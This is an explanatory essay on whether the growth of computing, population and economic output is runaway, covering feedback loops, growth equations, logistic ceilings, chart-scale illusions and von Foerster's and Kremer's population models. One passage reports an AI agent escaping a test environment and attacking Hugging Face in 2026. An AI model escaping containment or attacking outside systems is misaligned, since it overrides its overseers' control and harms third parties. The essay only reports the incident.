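# Is the growth of computing and the internet a runaway, self-reinforcing process?

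## What would make growth self-reinforcing or runaway

Growth is self-reinforcing when a larger quantity causes larger additions to itself. Animal populations grow this way, since more parents have more young, and so does money that earns interest. World population and world economic output have multiplied many times in the past two centuries. Computing power and the internet started much later and have grown faster. Some writers conclude that a runaway process is already under way, but "runaway" has several meanings, and a quantity can fit one without fitting the others.

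### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, one thing changes a second, and the second changes the first. Penn State's course page *Types of Feedbacks and Their Effects* explains the idea with a bank account that pays 6% a year. The bank adds each year's interest to the balance, so the larger balance earns more interest the next year. A balance of $100 earns $6 in the first year, $6.36 in the second and $6.74 in the third. It passes $200 after twelve years, $400 after twenty-four and $1,600 after forty-eight.

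A loop like this one is positive, or reinforcing. A negative, or balancing, loop counteracts change. In Penn State's example, more deer cause more road collisions, which kill deer, and fewer deer then mean fewer collisions.

A reinforcing loop can also level off. RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, illustrates this with a series. Suppose an initial change of size D causes a further change of gD, which causes another of g²D, and so on. If g (the "gain") is below one, the changes shrink each time round and the total settles at D/(1 − g). With a gain of one half, the total is twice the original change. RealClimate puts the Earth's climate in this class, with plenty of positive feedback but no runaway. In the savings account, each year's interest is 1.06 times the last, so the gain is above one and the growth is runaway.

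Still, hardly anyone would call a savings account a runaway process. Saying why takes an equation.

### The basic growth equation

Economists often write growth that depends on its own size as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the quantity, dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The power r is the returns exponent, and it fixes how strongly the additions depend on the size already reached. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from this equation in a study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but it applies to anything that grows.

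At r = 0, A's growth doesn't depend on its size, so there is no feedback and A gains the same amount every year. Savings would grow in a straight line like this if a bank paid $6 a year on the original deposit and no interest on the interest.

When r = 1, the additions are proportional to the size, and the amount grows exponentially as A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting amount. An ordinary savings account grows this way, because twice the balance earns twice the interest.

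When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the additions. With r = 2, A grows like a bank balance whose interest rate rises in proportion to the balance: 6% on $100, 12% on $200, 24% on $400. If the bank adds interest continuously, the first doubling takes eight years and four months, the second four years and two months, and the third just over two years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into sixteen years and eight months, when the formula gives an infinite balance. This is called hyperbolic growth, and the date when the formula reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity.

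The bank would change its terms or fail well before then. Ord similarly takes a singularity to mean that something missing from the model must take over before that date. In *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, Hüsler and Sornette (2011) also treat a singularity in a fitted curve as a sign of a coming change of regime. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind of super-exponential growth, which is growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord shows that some other kinds never reach a singularity.

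Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A grows, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises if r is above 1. At r = ½, for example, A grows as the square of time. The growth is self-reinforcing, because a bigger A still brings bigger additions, but its percentage rate keeps falling. Runaway growth, in the strict sense, is self-reinforcing growth whose percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. This requires r above 1, so the savings account's growth is not runaway.

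### Ceilings

Nothing in the basic equation ever stops the growth. The usual repair is to take the exponential case and subtract a damping term:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is a ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the damping term hardly matters and growth is close to exponential. As A rises, the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line from k to zero, which it reaches at A = K, where the two terms cancel. The result is the logistic curve, or S-curve.

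*Wildebeest in the Serengeti* (Stratton, 2012) uses a well-measured herd to teach the logistic equation. A cattle virus had cut the herd from over a million to about 200,000 by 1900, and repeated outbreaks kept it low. After Kenya vaccinated its cattle, the virus was gone by 1963 and the herd grew back past a million, levelling off near 1.2 million from about 1975. The logistic curve matches the general shape of this growth, but the herd rose above the curve in the wet years of the mid-1970s, and a severe drought reduced it to below a million in 1994. Food limits the herd, but the equation uses the number of animals as a stand-in for food instead of including it directly.

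Damping can end hyperbolic growth as well as exponential growth, and early on it is hard to see. Consider four accounts that all start at $100 and all grow at a pace of 6% a year to begin with:

| Type of growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (r = 0) | $130 | $160 | $190 | $196 |
| Exponential (r = 1) | $135 | $182 | $246 | $261 |
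| Hyperbolic (r = 2) | $143 | $250 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of $300 | $132 | $165 | $198 | $204 |

After five years, the highest and lowest balances differ by only $13. Real data contain errors, so a record that short could fit any of the four.

### Doubling time and logarithmic axes

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time of ln 2/k, or about 0.69 divided by the growth rate k. The rule of 70 approximates this by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a unit of an economics textbook, warns that the rule works poorly when growth rates are high or changing. China's income per person grew by an average of 4.52% a year from 1960 to 2010. By the rule, it should have doubled every 15.5 years, but the first doubling took 22 years and the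 second took 13.

When a quantity grows faster than exponentially, its doubling time shrinks. The doubling time lengthens under logistic growth, and the quantity never doubles again once it has passed half its ceiling.

Changes like these are hard to judge by eye on an ordinary chart, where each step up the vertical axis adds the same amount, because every kind of fast growth curves upward. On a logarithmic axis, each step multiplies by the same factor, as in 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so it appears as a straight line, and the line's steepness gives the percentage growth rate. Growth faster than exponential bends upward, and growth that is levelling off bends downward. A downward bend doesn't prove there is a ceiling, because the linear account in the table also bends downward, as the same $6 becomes a shrinking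 percentage of the balance.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the standard example of growth that forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore used such an axis in 1965, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that the line has stayed roughly straight for more than fifty years. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies a quantity by about 33 million, but the growth rate stays constant at about 41% a year. A straight line of this kind is therefore not a sign of runaway growth, however long it continues.

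### Three claims inside one word

Calling a process "runaway" can mean that the quantity feeds its own growth, that its percentage growth rate is rising, or that this rate will keep rising until something drastic happens. Each claim needs different evidence.

Showing that a quantity feeds its own growth requires finding the mechanism and checking that it works. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) separates "Replicative" growth, in which existing units help to make new ones, from "Direct" growth, in which something else makes them. Human population growth is replicative, but the growth in humanoid robots is currently direct, because human-run factories build them and don't need robots to do it. A forecast of a billion humanoids by 2050 doesn't make their growth replicative. The best evidence that a quantity feeds its own growth comes from cases in which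 an outside event changed the quantity and its later growth responded.

Showing that a percentage growth rate is rising takes a long record and a line that bends upward on a logarithmic axis by more than errors in the data could explain. A rising rate and feedback can each occur without the other. World population feeds its own growth because children grow up to become parents. This growth was runaway before the 1960s, when the rate rose along with the population, as Hüsler and Sornette describe. But in the curve that Zaccone and colleagues fitted to the United Nations' central projection, the rate falls from about 0.88% a year in 2025 to 0.49% in 2050, even though the same feedback continues.

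Past growth cannot establish that the growth rate will keep rising. The rate can climb for a while and then settle at a higher constant level, which is what Ord expects if the time needed for one trip around the loop cannot fall below some minimum. Growth also depends on the resources it consumes. *Modes of growth in dynamic systems* (Garrett, 2012) presents a physical model in which growth draws down a reservoir of energy or material. In this model, explosive growth is possible only while new reserves expand at least two-thirds as fast as the system itself, though that fraction depends on an assumption about geometry.

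Garrett uses rain as an example. A cloud droplet that collects water vapour grows more slowly as it gets bigger. Once its radius passes roughly 20 micrometres, it can also grow by colliding with other droplets, which are in effect a new reservoir of water, and its growth becomes explosive. Anyone predicting that computing or output will keep accelerating would need to identify a comparable new reservoir and say how much of it is left.

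### Growth from outside

Growth can also be steep because people keep adding resources. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling chip density at the same pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling at a steady rate while each researcher's productivity fell sharply. The chip industry's own sales may have paid for the extra researchers, which would make the growth self-reinforcing, or the money may have come from elsewhere, and the growth curve would look the same in both cases.

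It is similarly hard to tell whether falling costs are part of a reinforcing loop. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as the total number built rises. If experience cuts costs, and lower costs bring in more buyers, that's a reinforcing loop. But costs might also fall over time because of progress in other industries. When production grows exponentially, the total made so far does too, so experience and time rise together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that in this situation, forecasts from Wright's law are similar to forecasts based on time alone.

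Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, got around this by studying American arms production in the Second World War. Battlefield needs set demand, largely regardless of price, and output surged and then dropped instead of growing smoothly. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring, yet the labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout. Lafond and colleagues used 152 monthly records of labour productivity, cost data on more than 500 products and indices of contract prices. They attribute roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to an outside trend, with large differences between products. So producing more does lower costs, but the wartime data can't show whether lower costs then bring in more buyers, which the loop also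 requires, because the army wasn't buying on price.

### The loops behind population, output and computing

Five loops could in principle be at work in the growth of population, output, computing and the internet:

- More people have more ideas, and better farming and medicine then support more people.
- An economy that produces more can invest more in machines and buildings, which raise production.
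- Cheaper chips find new uses, and the larger market pays for the research and factories that make chips cheaper again.
- Each new user makes a network more useful to the others, which attracts further users.
- AI systems help with AI research, which produces more capable AI systems.

These loops share parts, which makes it harder to judge any one of them alone. Two loops that wouldn't run away separately can run away together, as a model by Hüsler and Sornette shows. In one version of the model, technology's growth rate is proportional to the population, and the population's growth rate rises as the ¾ power of technology. If either quantity is held fixed, the other grows exponentially, at a constant rate. If both can change, both go to infinity at the same finite date, because once they are large, technology follows the basic growth equation with r = 1.75. (This follows from dividing one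 equation by the other.) Hüsler and Sornette offer the model as an illustration, not as a faithful picture of the economy.

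## Why the last two centuries look like a vertical rise

The argument that these loops have already run away usually starts with a chart. On a linear scale, world population over the past ten thousand years stays near the bottom almost to the right-hand edge, then rises steeply after about 1800. Output and energy use follow much the same curve, and computation, which hardly existed before the twentieth century, rises even more sharply. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, the retired physicist Nielsen (2017) writes that the population reached its first billion around 1800, after all of prehistory and most of history. The second billion took about 130 years, the third 29, and the seventh 13.

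Together, the chart and the loops are fairly strong evidence of runaway growth. Each rising quantity plausibly helps raise the others, and none has gone back to its old level, so it would not be obviously wrong to call this an explosion.

### Good's explosion and Tyler's

The word "explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them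 how to keep it under control.

Good's intelligence explosion cannot start until a machine outdoes every human at every kind of intellectual work. The programmer Tim Tyler drops this condition in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. He thinks Good's definition fails to carve "nature at the joints", because an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm. In his view, people and their machines together already form such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without sophisticated machinery. Software already does a good deal of programming too, by translating high-level languages into machine code, reorganising programs and testing them for errors.

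Networks of people design today's machines, with help from other machines, and both the networks and the machines are improving. Tyler therefore calls it a fallacy to object that people design the machines and individual people aren't getting any cleverer. The internet is the latest of several accelerators. Tyler traces the process back to the first brains, which let animals simulate an action before risking it. It sped up when animals began using intelligence to choose mates, and again with inheritance outside the genes, with tools and with networks.

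He also doesn't expect a sudden jump when humans are no longer involved, because by then machines will already be writing most of the code, and people will be reviewing it less and less often as they come to trust the results.

The strength of this claim depends on what "explosion" means. In a synopsis of the essay, Tyler defines it as exponential growth due to a chain reaction, like the one in a nuclear bomb. Exponential growth has r = 1, like the growth of a savings account, so it isn't runaway in the strict sense. Tyler makes a good case that the loop exists, but that alone doesn't show that the percentage growth rate is rising.

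### When did it start?

Others agree that the great change has begun but give very different dates for it. Many of them call it "the singularity", by which they loosely mean a change so fast and deep that nobody can see past it, rather than the date at which a fitted curve goes to infinity.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argues that the singularity has already happened. It was the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and it was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi finds in that period each of the changes a singularity should bring. Technology grew exponentially, yet its long-term course was unpredictable. Distance and time limited people less than before, people embraced a fusion with machines, and markets and bureaucracies spread across the world as vast, inhuman systems for processing information. Shalizi calls this a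 "semi-crank pet notion", but the economic historian Brad DeLong takes up the idea and divides the change into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns of modern life.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) is closer to Tyler's view. The paper says the intelligence explosion "is already here" and follows several earlier ones, which came with larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy. Each joined individuals into a unit that could do more than any member understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could run a grain accounting system without knowing what it did for the economy. However, the paper gives a history of how thinking has been organised and doesn't include growth rates.

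Leaders of AI companies give more recent dates. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". He bases this partly on feedback loops in which researchers use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and the money AI earns pays for more computing infrastructure to run better AI. He adds that robots that build other robots are not far off. In January 2026 Elon Musk said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity" and pointed to exponential growth from better algorithms, chips and data (LaPresse, 2026).

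Altman went further in July 2026, days after an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In the same article, the analyst Brian Jackson objected that the models had been pursuing a task humans gave them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. By December Altman had moved the date back, saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He also described full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pressed, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go.

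In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined "singularity". He has a point, because people use the term differently. For Musk, it is a point of no return at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Jackson looks for an AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the threshold as technology that can improve itself. On Tyler's reading, civilisation crossed that threshold long ago. Marcus holds the executives to Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at all tasks, not just many.

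The proposed dates range from the first brains to a moment slightly in the future. They vary so widely partly because people use the word loosely, and partly because the curve has no sharp bend that would mark a single date.

### The knee that moves

A quantity that doubles ten times at even intervals across a chart ends at 1,024 times its starting size. The last doubling takes it from 512 to 1,024, so half the rise happens in the final tenth of the time. The first five doublings take it only to 32, about 3% of the final height, so the first half of the chart looks like a flat line.

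Suppose a quantity stands at 1 in 1700 and doubles every twenty years, a constant growth rate of about 3.5% a year. One person charts it from 1700 to 1900, and another from 1800 to 2000. Both use linear axes and scale the vertical axis to fit the highest value.

| Year | Value | Height on the 1700–1900 chart | Height on the 1800–2000 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1 | 0.1% | – |
| 1800 | 32 | 3% | 0.1% |
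| 1860 | 256 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 1880 | 512 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 1900 | 1,024 | 100% | 3% |
| 1960 | 8,192 | – | 25% |
| 1980 | 16,384 | – | 50% |
| 2000 | 32,768 | – | 100% |

On the first chart, growth appears to take off in the middle of the nineteenth century and is close to vertical by 1900. On the second chart, 1900 is in the flat part. If the "knee" is where the line leaves the bottom tenth of the chart, it falls in 1834 on the first and 1934 on the second, though the growth rate did not change in either year.

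The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of the singularity, wrote that exponential growth turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". The blogger amitp (2005) objected that exponential curves have no knee. The apparent knee moves when the curve is redrawn at a different scale, but it is always near the right-hand edge, so it always seems recent. Defining the knee by a rule, such as "the point where the slope passes one", gives a date, but that date changes when the units change from dollars to thousands of dollars.

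Altman describes this effect himself when he writes that the curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and that it is one smooth curve. That seems right for an exponential, but such a curve has no point where a takeoff could start, so his claim that one has started has to rest on the self-reinforcing loops.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reproduces charts by Philip Winston that show how the same effect shifts as the time range grows. In the first chart, the vertical rise is thirty years ahead. When the chart is extended by ten years, that stretch looks flatter and a new vertical rise appears at the new edge. Kelly concludes that this kind of singularity is an illusion that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential curve.

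Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same at every point, but argued that absolute levels matter. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. Both increases were three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed far more lives.

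This is a good reply. A quantity growing at a steady rate can cross a level that matters for some outside reason, which is one legitimate way the present could be special. But crossing that level doesn't make the growth runaway. A savings account earning 6% still earns 6% when it holds enough to buy a house.

### What the numbers can show

The axis effect can't fully explain the vertical rise, though. World population has multiplied about eightfold since 1800, doubling roughly every 75 years. At that pace, counting back from a billion people in 1800 would give a population of one in the fifth century BC, around the time the Athenians were building the Parthenon. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history, a conclusion that rests on the population figures rather than the shape of the curve.

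Growth rates also show changes that are easy to misread on an ordinary chart, where the population line kept getting steeper after the percentage rate had begun to fall. Based on Nielsen's dates, the population grew by an average of about 0.5% a year as it rose from one billion to two, and by 1.9% a year from three billion to four. The rise from five billion to six took only 12 years, the shortest of all, but the rate had fallen to 1.5%.

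Something similar happened with the "Great Acceleration", environmental scientists' name for the surge in human activity after about 1950. Will Steffen and colleagues published charts in 2004 and saw a sharp change of slope around the 1950s in every one. Nielsen (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, analysed 23 such series, with growth rates as a main tool. He found no abrupt acceleration around 1950 or at any other time, and a general slowing in the second half of the century. Both descriptions can fit the same data, because yearly additions can keep growing while the percentage growth rate falls. *Towards a better understanding of the Anthropocene* (2023) suggests "Great Rapid Increase" as a better name.

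Nielsen is more convincing on 1950 than on the two million years before it. He argues that population and output followed hyperbolic paths for all that time and that the industrial revolution did not affect them, but evidence that old is thin. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reviewed several sets of estimates, some archaeological, and found very little support for the hyperbolic pattern. But he was confident that economic growth sped up over the centuries surrounding the industrial revolution.

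Other measures rose sharply along with output. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, charted six measures of human well-being and power that had decent global estimates going back thousands of years, including income per person and the share of people living in a democracy. They stay nearly flat for millennia, then jump between about 1800 and 1870. The jump was still there when a reader redrew the chart on a logarithmic scale. Growth at a constant rate would be a straight line on that scale, so the choice of axis can't have produced the jump.

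This is better evidence of a real break than any chart on ordinary axes, but Muehlhauser calls his long-run estimates pretty uncertain, and he could only use measures for which some data survive. He had no such series for happiness or slavery, and he guesses that the share of people enslaved would not follow the same simple shape. The six measures are also not independent, because technology, energy and wealth reinforce each other, as he points out. And a share of the population, such as the share living in democracies, can rise suddenly but can't keep accelerating, because it can't pass 100%.

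His charts also include a real example of the moving window. Income per person fell between the years 1000 and 1300 and later recovered, which must have mattered a lot to people at the time. The fall is easy to see on a chart that ends in 1800, but it disappears into the flat part of a chart that includes the modern era.

How sharp a turn the industrial revolution was remains an open question. Freitas-Groff raised it in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a reply to Muehlhauser, but accepted that the change was very large. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) compares the size of the world economy with its doubling time on logarithmic scales. The industrial revolution looks almost perfectly on trend in that comparison, though AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude. Growth rates would be higher after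 1800 than before under either a steadily accelerating curve, which David Roodman has modelled, or a series of separate growth modes, which Robin Hanson prefers.

Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* treats the singularity thesis as fundamentally a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow. Some of the newest claims about AI are also about rates. The AI company Anthropic has a safety policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It applies when the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI's own research work, rather than extra computing power, plausibly explains the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from an outside assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold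 by November 2026. Evidence could show that claim to be wrong because it compares two rates, whereas it is hard to see what could count against "we are in the singularity".

### Does the present still stand out?

If the explosion has been going on since the first brains, it was already happening in the Jurassic, so the claim that it is happening now adds little. Kelly makes a version of this objection. He writes that if evolution counts as a kind of intelligence, then intelligence has been bootstrapping itself all along, with no discontinuity to mark on a chart.

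Tyler would probably accept most of this. He argues against the belief that an explosion will begin suddenly at some future date, and he set out to describe a process with no sharp beginning. He could add that the present is different because machines are taking over the design of machines, one kind of task at a time. The pace is also different. Tyler quotes an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that, over the past 550 million years, the largest nervous systems took roughly fifteen million years for each doubling in size, while the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two.

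One of those figures describes the size of an animal's nervous system and the other describes the power of a machine. If they described a single quantity, its doubling time would have shrunk about ten-million-fold, which would be runaway growth on any definition, but joining them assumes the continuity that Tyler needs to prove. The biological trend doesn't establish a chain reaction either, because the largest brains could have kept growing for half a billion years without their size speeding up the growth. Tyler's list of accelerators has a similar gap. For example, the claim that the internet accelerated the process means that some rate was higher after it than before, but the essay doesn't give the two rates.

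The choice of curve matters here too. Sliding an exponential along the time axis has the same effect as changing the units of size, so no date on the curve stands out. The doubling time is also constant, so people living on Tyler's exponential could not use it to tell how far along the curve they were. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time shrinks as the singularity approaches, so they could tell roughly how close it was from how long the last doubling took. On one that Nielsen uses as an illustration, the doubling time is 540 years starting from AD 1000, 490 years from 1100 and 40 years from 2000. Even there he finds no moment when slow growth turns into fast, because plotting one divided by the size turns the whole curve into a straight line.

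## World population: accelerating growth until the 1960s

Births alone would make the population grow exponentially, but a second feedback loop could also raise the percentage growth rate. More people have more ideas, some of which increase the food supply, and more food lets more children survive and grow up to have ideas of their own. If this loop works, couples in a large population can raise more children than couples in a small one, and growth is runaway in the strict sense.

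### Von Foerster's equation

Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, accepted this for creatures like fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for a fixed supply of food. They thought people might be different because people communicate. Communication lets them form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition might play that game better, so the paper assumes that the growth rate rises as a power of the population:

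dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

N is the number of people, and a₀ and k are constants to be found from data. This is the basic growth equation with r = 1 + 1/k. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They threw out any that seemed to be copied from another and fitted the curve to the rest, without the 1958 figure. The result was

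N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. With k at 0.99, r is almost exactly 2, so doubling the population quadruples the number of people it adds each year. Each doubling takes half of the time left before the singularity. (The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.50.) Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

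The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact date a joke and points out that the paper gives it an error of five and a half years either way. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't believe the forecast literally and wanted to draw attention to birth control. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, remembers its purpose in much the same way. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to a little over two children.

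The date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. In the table below, the actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the last comes from Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
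| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

The formula's estimate for 2023 is too high even if the singularity is moved to 2032, the late end of the error range. With the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 20 billion people.

For thirty years, though, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the equation only began to lose accuracy around 1993. But the growth rate had started to fall long before then. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0% a year, while the formula implied 1.6%. By the 1980s it was growing by 1.8% a year, while the formula implied 2.4%. The population stayed above the curve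 only because it had started with a lead. Anyone who tracked only the population and not its growth rate would have noticed the change about two decades late.

### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a larger population grows faster. The economist Michael Kremer derived this relationship from a model of how people produce food and ideas.

In his model, output depends on technology and labour, but the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before:

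Y = Ap^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is a number below one. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises when income per person is above subsistence level and falls when income is below it. Population therefore settles at the size that technology can support, and better technology raises population rather than income per person.

Technology improves because people invent things. Kremer gives everyone the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. An invention such as the plough costs no more to invent if a million people will use it than if a thousand will. So twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then gp, where g is research productivity per person. Combining this with the Malthusian assumption gives

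growth rate of population = gp / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which means that r = 2, as in von Foerster's fit.

Kremer applies the model to the world as a whole or to regions with no contact, because inventions cross borders. India and China could therefore have enormous populations without always leading in technology. Belgium, similarly, is rich because it can make good use of technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it. A more serious difficulty is that crowding makes people poorer, and poor people may have less chance to invent. Assuming land accounts for a third of output, Kremer calculates that a larger population would slow technological progress only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

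The model predicts runaway growth even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of population then rises as roughly the ⅔ power of population, which gives an r of about 1.67, still well above one.

Kremer tested the model on a table of world population that runs from 125,000 people a million years ago, growing by about 0.0003% a year, to 5.3 billion in 1990. He found that annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, and that a population near zero would have had growth near zero, as the model predicts. Von Foerster's constants imply a similar figure, 0.56 points per billion. When Kremer estimated the power from the data, r was between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on which years he included and how he weighted them.

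### Regions cut off by the sea

A correlation like this can't show that population causes growth, since something else could have driven both. Kremer therefore looked for a case where an outside event had separated populations of different sizes. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. People on either side started with similar technology, but the larger regions had more people. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Europeans reached the Americas.

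| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked some of the mainland's tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the five regions had a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order at random.

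This is the best evidence for the link from people to ideas, because the rising sea had nothing to do with how inventive anyone was. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in climate, soil and wildlife as well as size. The model also predicts the regions' ranking better than their actual densities. It reproduces the Old World's density only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as Kremer found in the world data. Even then, it predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. Kremer suggests that some of the gap comes from errors in the early figures and from treating sub-Saharan Africa as fully connected to the rest of the Old World.

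### How much rests on ancient figures

Nobody counted the world's population for most of the period these curves cover. Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For the years after 200 BC, McEvedy and Jones added up other people's regional estimates, which rest mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier years, they had only archaeology and anthropology to work from.

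Other estimates differ widely. McEvedy and Jones put the population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while Edward Deevey put it at 86.5 million. For the time of Christ, the figures that Kremer reprints range from 133 million to 300 million. Some series agree more closely, but they aren't all independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. In a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, DeLong warns that agreement among authorities doesn't show that their estimates are correct.

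Kremer has a good answer to part of this. Early growth was so slow that an estimate of it could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be very close to zero. His results also hardly change when he leaves out data from before 200 BC, and he finds the same pattern in three rival series.

But if the early growth rates only have to be close to zero, they reveal little about the shape of the curve. A long, slow exponential followed by a sudden speed-up would also give tiny rates at first and large ones at the end. Kremer's own table includes a long period when growth slowed instead of accelerating. The population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 BC and 200 BC, but by only 0.07% a year from AD 1 to 1600, when there were many more people. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests partly explain the slowdown. Some of it might also be an artefact, because the estimates switch from one kind of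 evidence to another in 200 BC. These figures make it easier to understand why Garfinkel found very little support for a hyperbola in the older data.

Von Foerster's formula also fits the distant past poorly. It gives 16 million people in 10,000 BC, four times the figure in Kremer's table, and 95 million in AD 1, a little over half of Kremer's figure. The paper extends the curve back to a population of one, "Adam", and dates him to 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

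Yakovenko, a physicist, went back over 12,000 years of estimates and found distinct stages instead of one hyperbola. From 10,000 BC to 3000 BC, the population grew almost exponentially and took about 1,900 years to double. It then gradually sped up. Yakovenko describes both stages with the equation

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

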